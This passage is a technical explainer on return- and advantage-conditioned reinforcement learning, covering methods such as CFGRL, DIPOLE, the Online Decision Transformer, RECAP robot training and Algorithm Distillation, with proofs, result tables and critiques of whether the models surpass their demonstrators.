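One way to avoid impossible requests is to sample the target from the model's own predictions, tilted towards high returns. Chen and colleagues did this in their shortest-path problem. The network predicted a probability for each path length $k$ up to a maximum $T$, and the decoder multiplied it by a strong preference for short paths:

$$P(k) \propto P_{\text{model}}(k) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

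With a maximum of 10 steps, a three-step path gets about 110 times as much extra weight as a six-step path. But if the model gives a length zero probability, the tilt leaves it at zero. The tilt favours the best outcomes among those the model gives nonzero probability, so the quality of the result depends on whether the model's predictions are right.

### Checking requests against a value function

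Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, use a value function to check each action before the model takes it. Their method, Doctor, works as follows at each step:

1. Sample several targets close to the requested one.
2. Generate a candidate action for each target.
3. Estimate the value of each candidate with a learned value function.
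4. Take the action whose estimated value is closest to the request.

When a request exceeds the value of every candidate, the closest candidate is also the most valuable, so Doctor acts as a value maximiser. Pei and colleagues prove that the error at each step is at most the distance from the request to the nearest candidate's true value, plus twice the value function's error. Adding candidates can reduce only the first term.

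Doctor and the Decision Transformer were tested on two medium-replay datasets, Hopper and Walker2d, with the best episodes removed. When asked for returns near and above the highest that remained, Doctor came closer to the requested returns than the Decision Transformer did. Low requests can also be hard to meet. In a small maze, Doctor earned 80 points when asked for 80, but 38 when asked for 10.

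Doctor averaged 85.5 on the full versions of the nine running datasets. It beat the best recorded episode by three to five points on four of them and by a negligible 0.1 on a fifth.

Yang and Zhang build the value function into training instead. They add random noise to the requested return and penalise the model when raising the request lowers the estimated value of its action, or lowering the request raises it. They train the value function by bootstrapping, using the actions the model would choose if asked for more than the recorded return.

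With this training, the model can beat the best recorded episode when asked for a higher return. On HalfCheetah medium, it scored 65.3 when asked for a high return, against 45.0 for the best recorded episode. The gap between its requested and achieved returns was 12.4, about what a model would have if it met every request up to 65 and then levelled off. It averaged 95.2 over the nine datasets and beat the best recorded episode on eight of them.

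The value function probably makes the difference. Yang and Zhang prove that, as the requested return grows without limit, their model chooses the action with the highest estimated value, if the data include every action. They also use the 2022 bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues to explain the closer match, but they quote it without the return-coverage term. If no episode achieved the requested return, coverage is zero and the original bound gives no guarantee.

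A model can score well without matching the target it is given. QT beats the best recorded episode on most of these datasets, but it has the largest average gap between target and achieved scores in the table because its training pushes it towards the most valuable action regardless of the target.

### A reweighting that can't lower the return

Advantages give a stronger guarantee than return labels. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove that multiplying the demonstrator's action probabilities by any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the advantage gives a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator.

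Let $\beta$ be the demonstrator's policy, $A(s,a)$ the advantage and $f$ the function. The new policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\, f(A(s,a))}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ is the average of $f$ over the demonstrator's actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take one state and draw two actions from the demonstrator independently, with advantages $A$ and $A'$. Since $f$ never decreases, the larger advantage never has the smaller weight, and so

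$$(A - A')\,(f(A) - f(A')) \ge 0$$

Multiplying this out and averaging over both draws gives $\mathbb{E}_\beta[A f(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\beta[A]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[f(A)]$. The demonstrator's average advantage over itself is zero, so the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by $Z(s)$ shows that the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state.

It remains to go from single states to whole episodes. On average, an action's advantage is the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. When these terms are added up along an episode, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel. What remains is

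$$J(\pi) - J(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\right] \ge 0$$

The proof also holds in stochastic environments, because advantages are already averaged over random outcomes. But it assumes that the advantages are exact, and it covers only the first yardstick. If several demonstrators supplied the data, $\beta$ is their combined behaviour, and the new policy could still be worse than the best of them.

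Return conditioning also multiplies the demonstrator's probabilities by a weight, $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$, but this weight is the chance of earning exactly $g$, which doesn't necessarily rise with the advantage. In the first of the two bets described earlier, the safe action has the higher advantage, but a target of 1 gives it a weight of zero, so the model does worse than the demonstrator.

Tasks that end in success or failure are an exception. If the only possible returns are 1 and 0, the probability of earning 1 is the action's value, which rises with its advantage, so the theorem applies to return conditioning. This is why a target of 1 beat the demonstrator's average in the second bet.

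### Turning up the weight

The theorem also holds if $f$ is raised to a power $w$, which Frans and colleagues call the *guidance weight*. In the second bet, where the good action succeeds 90% of the time and the poor one 10%, weighting each action by its chance of success to the power $w$ gives:

| Guidance weight | Probability of the good action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the demonstrator) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
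| 1 (ordinary conditioning) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

When there are only two actions, the program can compute these probabilities directly. Robot actions are continuous, so Frans and colleagues use a diffusion-type model, which turns random noise into an action. Image generators steer such models with *classifier-free guidance*, which runs the same network with and without a text prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Frans and colleagues' method, CFGRL, replaces the prompt with a label for good actions.

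The method relies on the *score*, the direction in which an action's log-probability rises fastest. Multiplying probabilities means adding scores, and Bayes' rule turns the unknown factor $f$ into the difference between two policies that a network can learn by imitation:

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_w(a \mid s) = \nabla_a \log \beta(a \mid s) + w\,\big(\nabla_a \log \beta(a \mid s, \text{good}) - \nabla_a \log \beta(a \mid s)\big)$$

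Here $\beta(a \mid s, \text{good})$ is the demonstrator's behaviour restricted to actions with the label "good". Training takes four steps:

1. Draw a recorded state and action, and label the action good if its estimated advantage is zero or more, and bad otherwise.
2. Replace the label with a blank 10% of the time, so that the network also learns the demonstrator's ordinary behaviour.
3. Mix the action with random noise in a random proportion.
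4. Train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the action, given the mixture, the state and the label.

At run time, the program starts from noise and refines the action in repeated steps. At each step, it runs the network once with a blank label and once with the label "good", and each run outputs a direction. The program then moves the action by $(1-w)$ times the blank-label direction plus $w$ times the "good" direction. The user can change $w$ without retraining. Most other ways of turning a value function into a policy fix the equivalent setting before training, so changing it requires retraining.

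### Results with and without a value function

Frans and colleagues tested the version of CFGRL with a value function on 17 simulated tasks, using four seeds and the same IQL value function for every method. It had the highest average on 11 tasks, tied for first on two and lost on four. Its largest gain was on the Robomimic "square" task, where it succeeded 50% of the time, against 16% for the next best method. The researchers chose the guidance weight for each task from five options, so a user would still need a way to choose one. The results table compares only learning methods, so it doesn't show whether CFGRL beat the agents and people who supplied the data.

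The other version, for tasks with a goal to reach, needs no value function. Its label is a state that the recorded episode later visited. As in the success-or-failure case, each action is weighted by its chance of leading to the goal, with later arrivals counting for less. A guidance weight of 1 gives ordinary goal-conditioned cloning. Frans and colleagues fixed the guidance weight at 3 for all 24 tasks. The table gives some of their success rates in percent, with averages computed from their full results.

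| Task | Weight 0 (no goal given) | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Robot arm moving a cube, from images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Average of all 24 tasks | 3 | 17 | 22 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 3 improved performance on 17 tasks, worsened it on three and left it unchanged on four. The gains were often larger in a two-level version, where one policy picks intermediate goals and another pursues them. In that version, the humanoid's success rate in the medium maze rose from 23% to 64%.

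The theorem guarantees little here because its baseline is a policy that isn't told which goal to reach. It doesn't guarantee that a weight of 3 beats a weight of 1 over a long episode, so the improvement in the last column is an experimental finding. Frans and colleagues don't report how often the demonstrators reached these goals, so the results show an improvement over imitation but not whether the model surpassed its demonstrators by any of the five yardsticks.

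### Why does the weight matter with yes-or-no labels?

When CFGRL uses a value function, its label is yes or no, so $f$ is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so in theory every positive guidance weight should give the same policy. Frans and colleagues point this out, but they found that higher weights still improved performance up to a point, after which performance fell. They suggest that it fell because the policy moved too far from the recorded data.

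The sampling procedure is a likely cause. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization*, note that adding scores in this way is exact only for the finished action. While the action still contains noise, the exact calculation needs a correction that takes a lot of computation, so the usual method leaves it out. The resulting approximation is reasonable for small weights and gets worse as the weight grows.

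The network's approximations can have a similar effect. Suppose a demonstrator's steering angles average 0 degrees, the good ones average 1 degree, and the network represents both distributions as bell curves of equal width. With a guidance weight of $w$, the guided policy is then a bell curve centred on $w$ degrees. At a weight of 3, the model usually steers at about 3 degrees, further than the typical good action. An exact calculation would return the recorded good actions in their original proportions.

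If this is right, the extra gain is a kind of extrapolation, and it can take the model towards the fifth yardstick, actions that nobody recorded. It helps when exaggerating what made the good actions different is likely to improve them further. Consistent with this, Frans and colleagues found that guidance worked and extrapolated better when one network learned both the ordinary and the good behaviour than when a separate network learned each.

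### Learning what to avoid

Liang and colleagues criticise CFGRL for lacking theoretical backing and for giving the same label, and so the same weight, to barely above-average actions and excellent ones. The first criticism is too strong for the general method, which the reweighting theorem covers, but it is fair for the effect of the guidance weight when labels are yes-or-no.

Their alternative, DIPOLE, trains two policies on the same data. One gives each action the weight $\sigma(\beta A)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is now a positive number that sets how sharply it rises. The other uses $1 - \sigma(\beta A)$, so it mostly learns from bad actions. At run time, the program pushes the action towards the first policy, $\pi^+$, and away from the second, $\pi^-$:

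$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \frac{\pi^+(a \mid s)^{1+\omega}}{\pi^-(a \mid s)^{\omega}} \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,\sigma(\beta A)\,e^{\omega \beta A}$$

Here $\mu$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\omega$ acts as the guidance weight. The last step works because $\sigma(x)/(1-\sigma(x)) = e^x$. The combined weight rises with the advantage, so the reweighting theorem applies to this policy too, and a larger $\omega$ now favours better actions even in theory. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with an advantage of −1 when $\omega$ is 0, and about 20 times when $\omega$ is 1. Training stays stable because neither policy is trained with a weight above 1, whereas multiplying the training loss by $e^{\beta A}$ directly can make the loss explode.

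Liang and colleagues compared the methods on nine robot tasks from ExORL, a benchmark whose data come from exploring agents. They used eight seeds. These averages are computed from their results:

| Method | Average return | Picks the best of several candidate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| CFGRL | 400 | no |
| DIPOLE | 408 | no |
| IFQL (imitation plus a value function) | 506 | yes |
| DIPOLE | 527 | yes |

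DIPOLE beat CFGRL on all nine tasks when it also generated 32 candidate actions and chose the one with the highest estimated value. Without that step, it won on only five, and its average was 2% higher than CFGRL's. IFQL, which imitates the data and then picks among candidates in the same way, came close to full DIPOLE. Most of DIPOLE's advantage in this test therefore comes from choosing among candidates, and there is only weak evidence that its two-policy design is better than yes-or-no labels.

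### One step of improvement

In the theorem, the value of an action depends on what the demonstrator does afterwards, including any mistakes. Suppose a courier can take a main road that always earns 4 points or a shortcut that leads to a fork. At the fork, turning right earns 10 points and turning left earns nothing, and the demonstrators turn right one time in ten. The shortcut therefore earns them 1 point on average, so its advantage is lower than the main road's.

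A model with a strong guidance weight learns to turn right at the fork, but it also learns to avoid the shortcut, because the advantages at the start are calculated as if whoever takes it will usually turn left. It earns about 4 points. A second round would measure advantages against the improved policy, which turns right, so the shortcut would be worth about 10 and the model would take it. Dynamic programming reaches the same answer without a separate round for each mistake, because it passes the value of the best recorded turn back to the start.

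Frans and colleagues describe the goal-reaching version of CFGRL as one step of policy improvement and say that a full solution would generally need many. The version with a value function achieves more than one step of improvement, because IQL learns its values by bootstrapping and estimates something close to the value of the best recorded actions. Its labels therefore already include some dynamic programming, but the theorem assumes that the labels are the demonstrator's own advantages, which they no longer are. A model can also take further steps by acting, relabelling the new episodes and training again, as RECAP does with real robots.

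## Can these models improve from their own experience?

These models can improve from their own experience. A model that acts, trains on the results and acts again is no longer limited to what its demonstrators did. How much it improves depends on how it learns from the new episodes. On simulated robots that learn to run, a Decision Transformer that only imitates its own episodes performs worse than the best recorded episode, but adding a learned value function often lets it surpass that episode. On real robots, repeating this cycle of acting and training has doubled the output of some models. One 2026 method has also worked faster than expert human operators, though only on part of a task.

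### Act, relabel, retrain

Upside-down reinforcement learning already worked this way in 2019. Srivastava and colleagues started with episodes of random play and repeated four steps:

1. Keep only the best episodes so far, up to a fixed number.
2. Train the network on them to predict the action from the state, the return that followed and the time it took.
3. Ask for slightly more than the average return of a few top episodes.
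4. Run the network on that request, with some randomness in its actions, and label each new episode with the return it actually earned.

The last step matters because most requests fail, and the new label makes even a failed episode usable for training.

The courier robot from the first section couldn't learn from its four recorded trips whether the tunnel was open. A robot in this loop can find out by occasionally choosing the tunnel at random. If the tunnel is open, a trip worth 13 points joins the record, and the network can learn to repeat it on request. But if the robot never tries the tunnel, it can't learn anything about it, however many rounds of retraining it goes through.

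Srivastava and colleagues compared their upside-down agents with standard algorithms over 20 runs per task. The agents solved a lunar-landing task, though more slowly than the best alternative. They beat both standard algorithms tested on a game based on *Doom*, but were much slower to learn to balance a double pendulum, and some runs failed. When all the reward came at the end of the episode, the standard algorithms became slow or unstable, or failed, while the upside-down agents kept much of their performance. The only original demonstrator was random play, which is easy to surpass.

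### Online Decision Transformer

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) took a Decision Transformer trained offline and continued training it on episodes it collected itself. The replay buffer starts with the highest-return offline episodes, and each new episode replaces the oldest. During data collection, the method conditions the model on twice an expert's return, then relabels each episode with the return it earned.

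The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action, so it has no built-in way to try anything new. The online version outputs a bell curve over actions, and training keeps that curve from becoming too narrow:

$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_\theta \ge \beta$$

Here $J$ is the usual imitation loss, $H$ is the *entropy* (a measure of how random the actions are), and $\beta$ is a fixed minimum for the entropy. The entropy is an average over a sequence of steps, so the model can act almost deterministically at some steps if it explores more at others.

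The table shows scores before and after 200,000 steps of new experience, averaged over ten seeds. It also lists the scores of the best recorded episodes from earlier sections.

| Dataset | Best recorded episode | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 99.6 | 67.0 | 97.5 |
| Walker2d medium | 92.0 | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 45.0 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 98.7 | 86.6 | 88.9 |
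| Walker2d medium-replay | 90.0 | 68.9 | 76.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 42.4 | 40.0 | 40.4 |

The model improved on five of the six datasets but never matched the best recorded episode. Across these six and two datasets for the four-legged Ant robot, its gains total about 50 points, 31 of them on Hopper medium. Its final average over all eight is 75.6, about the same as the 74.7 for IQL, which started higher and barely improved. In a small AntMaze, the online model's success rate rose from 53% to 89%.

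A lack of useful experience doesn't explain the stagnation on HalfCheetah. Soft actor-critic, trained from scratch, scored 55.7 after the same 200,000 steps. That is higher than every recorded episode in the two datasets, and about 13 points above the Decision Transformer, which also had a large dataset to learn from. On the other three robots, soft actor-critic did much worse than the online model.

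In a test on Hopper, the model quickly stopped improving without relabelling. A version with deterministic actions was unstable and eventually got worse. Before the online phase, the model's return on Hopper rose with the requested return over most of the range. Afterwards, almost any request produced about the same high return, so the model had apparently settled on a single way of running. Zheng and colleagues left open whether the loop always converges.

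### Luck inside the loop

Upside-down reinforcement learning doesn't always converge to the best policy when outcomes depend partly on chance. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves this using an example with two goals and two actions. Each action leads to its own goal 60% of the time and to the other 40% of the time, and the user asks for each goal equally often.

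The best policy takes the matching action every time and succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose the agent starts with that policy. It takes both actions equally often, because the user asks for both goals equally often. Now the program relabels each episode with the goal it reached. Among the episodes that reached the first goal, 60% used the matching action and 40% used the wrong one and got lucky. The retrained agent copies that mixture, so it succeeds with probability

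$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

The next round produces the same mixture of actions, so the success rate stays at 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. More data or more rounds would not change it.

The harm in this example comes from pooling data that the agent gathered under different requests. If the request stays the same, each round can build on the last. In the second of the two bets described earlier, the good action wins 90% of the time and the poor one 10%, and the demonstrator chose the good action 10% of the time. If the model is always asked for a win, and its new episodes replace the old ones in the training data, it chooses the good action 50% of the time after one round, 90% after two and 99% after three. Guidance weights of 1, 2 and 3 give the same figures, because each round multiplies each action's probability by its chance of winning one more time.

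This correction does not happen in the first bet. When asked for 1 point, the model always gambles, so its new data contains only gambles, and the rare wins reinforce that choice.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that the loop reaches an optimal policy when the environment is deterministic and comes close when there is only a little randomness. If each action in the example reached its own goal 99% of the time, the loop would settle on a policy that succeeds about 98% of the time, when the best possible is 99%.

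The guarantee has some gaps. From the second round on, a tiny amount of noise in the environment can change the policy abruptly, although the success rate changes smoothly. The main results hold for an unlimited number of rounds only under an extra condition, such as the deterministic version of the task having a single optimal policy. A modified loop that mixes some uniformly random action into every new policy does not need this condition. This mixing closely approximates the Online Decision Transformer's entropy rule. All the proofs assume a finite environment, unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly.

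### When the starting data are poor

In *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) identify a different weakness, which appears even without randomness. A return-conditioned model learns how the action changes with the return, but to improve, it needs to learn how the return changes with the action.

Their example is a one-step task where the action is a number from −1 to 1. The reward peaks at 1 when the action is 0, and falls to 0 at action −1 and to −1 at action 1. The recorded actions all lie close to the two ends. If the user asks for a reward of 1, the network has no example near that return and has to extrapolate. A value function can do better because the rewards near each end rise towards the middle, and following that slope leads to the peak. In their test, a standard value-learning algorithm found the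 peak quickly, and the Online Decision Transformer never did.

The remedy adds the slope to the training loss, as QT does offline, and fixes the weight on the value function at 0.1 during the online phase. The value function comes from TD3, a bootstrapping algorithm that learns two value estimates and uses the lower one to limit overestimation.

The difference is largest when the model starts from episodes of random play. Each score in the table is an average over five seeds, after up to 500,000 new steps.

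| Robot, random data | Imitation only | With value gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 29.1 | 76.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.2 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d | 14.1 | 57.9 |
| Ant | 25.0 | 71.7 |

On HalfCheetah and Ant, the imitation-only model finished slightly below where it had started. With better data, imitation alone again failed to beat the best recorded episode on any of the same six datasets. The version with value gradients beat the best episode on four of them, scoring 76.9 against 45.0 on HalfCheetah medium. The Value-Guided Decision Transformer's online phase, which also uses a value function, gave a similar result.

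Imitation contributed little to these gains. Over 12 running datasets, value gradients alone averaged 87.6 and the combination 88.4, while imitation alone averaged 55.1. Imitation mainly added stability on harder tasks. On a simulated robot hand, models trained on value gradients alone often collapsed during the online phase, and in mazes they did much worse than models trained on both.

Yan and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which is weaker than their experiments. They start from the 2022 bound on how far a model can fall short of its target, show that the bound grows quickly as the target rises, and conclude that the return must fall. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a looser upper bound allows a larger shortfall without implying that one occurs.

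Language models improve through reinforcement learning without a supervised loss, and Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, asked why this had failed for Decision Transformers. They blame relabelling, the step that the supervised version can't do without. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learn from episodes that a slightly older policy produced, and correct for the difference with a ratio:

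$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s, g)}$$

The ratio is correct only if $g$ is the return the model was asked for when it acted. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of choosing an action when asked for 7,200 points, but would have had a 1% chance if asked for the 1,500 it went on to earn. Relabelling puts 1% in the denominator. If training then raises the probability from 1% to 5%, the action's weight becomes 5, and the updates become unstable. In Luo and Zhu's tests, training with relabelling eventually collapsed on Hopper and made no progress on a door-opening task.

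Luo and Zhu's method keeps the original request. It returns the simulator to a saved state, generates several short continuations, and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. This version outperformed earlier online Decision Transformers. A physical robot can't return to an exact earlier state, so they also provide a version that uses a learned value function instead.

### RECAP: practice on real robots

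The robotics company Physical Intelligence has run the loop on physical robots. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their method, RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"), conditions the model on actions being better than usual rather than on a target score.

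This requires a value function. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Each step subtracts 1 point and a failed episode subtracts a large penalty, so the value of a state is roughly minus the number of steps still needed to succeed. A separate network learns to predict this value from the images and the instruction. It trains on the total reward that followed each state in the recorded episodes, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues chose this method for its simplicity and reliability.

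The advantage of an action compares the predictions 50 steps apart, which is one second of movement:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + \dots + r_{t+49} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose the robot needs an estimated 1,000 more steps, and one second later it needs 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot has saved 50 steps. If it still needed 980, the advantage would be −30.

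The program turns this number into text. If the advantage is above a threshold, the model's input includes the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Training then works as follows:

1. Train the value function on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then train the policy on the same data with the labels.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, labelling every action positive.
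3. Let the robots attempt the task. In some episodes, an operator takes over to correct a mistake, and the program labels those corrections positive.
4. Retrain both networks on all the data for the task so far, starting again from the networks of the first step so that errors don't build up over rounds.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps if necessary.

At run time the label is always positive. The reweighting theorem from the previous section covers this kind of policy. The user can also add guidance, but large guidance weights made the robot's movements too aggressive. Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold, which they usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive. For T-shirts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they allowed only about 10%, so the positive label went to the fastest work.

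Each round is also another policy improvement step, because adding the robot's own episodes to the data raises the standard for a positive label.

The main measure is *throughput*, the number of successes per hour. The last column gives a comparison with the policy from the second step, which had trained on demonstrations but hadn't yet practised.

| Task | Time limit | New episodes | Change in throughput |
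|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | two rounds of 300, no corrections | up 50% |
| Fold diverse laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | more than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | more than doubled |
| Assemble a cardboard box | 600 s | two rounds of 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections | doubled, after a fall in the first round |

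The failure rate also roughly halved on diverse laundry and espresso, and the final success rate was above 90% on every task except diverse laundry. One robot ran continuously for 13 hours making espresso drinks.

Another experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this entirely to reinforcement learning, without human corrections, but their appendix lists more than 650 correction episodes for the same experiment. The T-shirts-and-shorts task used no corrections, so it is cleaner evidence of what a robot can learn from its own attempts.

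### Do the labels beat other ways of using the data?

Amin and colleagues also trained on the T-shirts-and-shorts data with two other methods. *Advantage-weighted regression* imitates every action but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. Both could use the data that RECAP had collected, which slightly favoured them. Neither improved much on the policy trained only on demonstrations, and RECAP's throughput was by far the highest.

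Weighted regression succeeded fairly often but produced slow policies. Amin and colleagues point out that such methods give many actions almost no weight, which makes them a kind of filtered cloning, while RECAP trains on all the data and uses the label to separate good actions from bad. The PPO result is less informative because PPO was tested under conditions that don't suit it. It normally collects fresh data every few updates, which was impractical on real robots.

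### Did the robots surpass the people who taught them?

The RECAP results don't establish that the model surpasses its demonstrators. All the baselines are earlier versions of the model or versions trained in other ways, and an imitator can do much worse than the people it imitates. In the Q-Transformer experiments, for example, every demonstration succeeded, yet the model that imitated them mostly failed. Doubling an imitator's throughput may therefore only bring it up to its demonstrators' level.

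Amin and colleagues compare the policy's speed with a human's only once. They write that on T-shirts and shorts, the policy came to "closely resemble the expert data collector in terms of speed", which made it hard for an operator to provide useful corrections. This suggests that the policy matched a skilled demonstrator on the easiest laundry task, but they give no measurement to support it.

Some 2026 work in this line also lacks a human baseline. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) conditions a robot policy on a value between 0 and 1 and always requests 1 at run time. Successful episodes and the corrective parts of recoveries are labelled 1, and the mistakes that made the recovery necessary are labelled 0. Complete failures get a label that shrinks towards the end of the episode, so the model can still learn from a good approach that ended badly. After deliberate disturbances,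 such as a shifted object, the average success rate was 75%, compared with 20% for imitation. Many of the corrections came from people or from a planning program, so the robot's own practice explains only part of the gain.

*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) addresses exploration, which Amin and colleagues list as a weakness of RECAP. Robots that learn by trial and error tend to repeat similar movements as training goes on. In a simulated test, training on the most varied 512 of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all 1,024. ExToken groups the demonstrations by style and gives the policy a token for each group, so that the policy can try different styles on request.

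On four real tasks, such as pouring water and folding clothes, the starting model succeeded 69% of the time on average. One or two rounds of practice, each with 20 attempts per task and human corrections, raised the average to about 86% with an existing method and 93% with ExToken. Kong and colleagues tested each policy only 20 times per task, so the two methods differ by little more than one success per task, and the gain from practice is larger and more convincing than the gap between them.

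Physical Intelligence's successor, *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), does include a comparison with people. The method freezes the large model after some fine-tuning and compresses its representation of the current scene into one short vector, the "RL token". A small policy network uses this vector to adjust the movement that the large model proposes. A small value network, trained by bootstrapping, evaluates the adjusted movement, and a penalty keeps that movement close to the original. Success earns a reward of 1, discounted over time, so faster success is worth more.

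For between a few minutes and a few hours, the robots practised four precise tasks: installing screws, fastening zip ties, and plugging in chargers and Ethernet cables. The hardest phase of these tasks became up to three times faster, and the success rate for inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. On one of the most delicate phases, the trained policy was faster than an expert controlling the robot arms remotely, and it remained reliable.

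This result beats the best single demonstrator on speed in that phase. The comparison doesn't cover whole tasks or people working with their own hands. The small policy also receives neither a target return nor an advantage label, so its success is evidence for practice with a learned value function, not for reward conditioning.

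## Can a transformer trained on learning histories outdo the algorithm that produced them?

A transformer trained on another algorithm's learning histories can learn a new task in fewer attempts than that algorithm needed. There is much less evidence that it ends up better at the task than the algorithm, unless it also had better actions to copy during training. It does well on new tasks that resemble the training tasks and less well on others.

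The demonstrator here is a learning algorithm, and the training data records its improvement on many separate tasks. The robots in the previous section improved because engineers retrained their networks, but this transformer's weights stay fixed after training. It improves on a new task only because its input includes a growing record of its own attempts. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*.

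The model could outdo the algorithm in three ways. It might learn faster, earning more reward over the same number of attempts. It might end up performing better than the algorithm's final policy, which is the best single demonstrator. Or it might learn tasks unlike those in training.

### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced the method in three steps:

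1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, from scratch on each of many tasks, and save every observation, action and reward in order.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the current observation and a stretch of history that spans several episodes.
3. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task with an empty context, which fills up with its own attempts.

The loss is behaviour cloning with a long memory:

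$$-\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ of task $n$, and $h_{t-1}$ is everything before it. The model receives no target return. It can improve because the source algorithm's later actions in each history are better than its earlier ones. To predict the next action accurately, the network has to output slightly better behaviour than its context contains. At run time that better behaviour enters the context, and the next prediction is conditioned on it.

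Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent can't solve without exploring.

| Task | What the agent has to find out | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit (ten slot-machine arms, 100 pulls) | which arms pay | UCB, a classical bandit rule |
| Dark Room (9 by 9 grid) | where an invisible goal is | A3C, 100 parallel actors |
| Dark Room Hard (17 by 17 grid, one reward per episode) | the same | A3C |
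| Dark Key-to-Door | where an invisible key and door are | A3C |
| Watermaze (3D, from images) | where a hidden platform is | DQN, 16 parallel actors |

The frozen model learned in context on all the tasks. In the grid tasks its final score matched that of RL², a method that trains directly on reward across episodes, and in Watermaze its score was within 13% of RL²'s.

The main control was a model with the same architecture and long context, trained only on expert episodes. It failed to learn in most settings. Finding a hidden goal requires exploration, which expert episodes don't contain. The model improved slightly only in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode at a random place and sometimes starts near the key.

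In another test, Laskin and colleagues filled the context with part of the source algorithm's history on a new task. The expert-only model stayed at about the level of the behaviour in its context, while the Algorithm Distillation model improved until it was nearly optimal. The context has to be long enough to show progress, and near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes.

### Learning faster than the source

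Algorithm Distillation needed far fewer steps than its source algorithm on the grid tasks and Watermaze, partly because of how the source ran. A3C's 100 actors share one network, so each improves from the experience of all 100. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's history separately, and the transformer learned to improve at that pace using only its own experience.

They also tested a source with a single actor, which trained for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks. The transformer was trained on only every tenth episode, so each history had 200 episodes and performance appeared to improve ten times as fast. On new tasks, the transformer again learned much faster than the source.

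A formula from Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps to explain why this works. With unlimited data, the model's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_M P(M \mid x)\, P_\phi(a \mid x, M)$$

where $x$ is the context, $M$ is a possible task and $\phi$ is the source. In effect the model infers which task it faces, then acts as the source would on that task. If the context contains everything the source knew, the source's choice depends on the context alone. The inference then makes no difference, and the ideal model copies the source exactly, slow learning included.

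The speed-up must therefore come from contexts that omit part of the learning history, such as nine episodes in ten. The model works out the task from the remaining episodes and acts as the source did after ten times as much practice. In Dark Room, a single visit to the goal identifies the task, but a source that learns by small weight changes needs many more episodes to learn to return there reliably.

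### Ending higher than the source

The same formula implies a limit on the transformer's performance, because it only averages over actions the source would take. Consistent with this, Laskin and colleagues found that the source's final scores were slightly higher than the transformer's, although the source trained a separate network for each task and the transformer used one for all of them.

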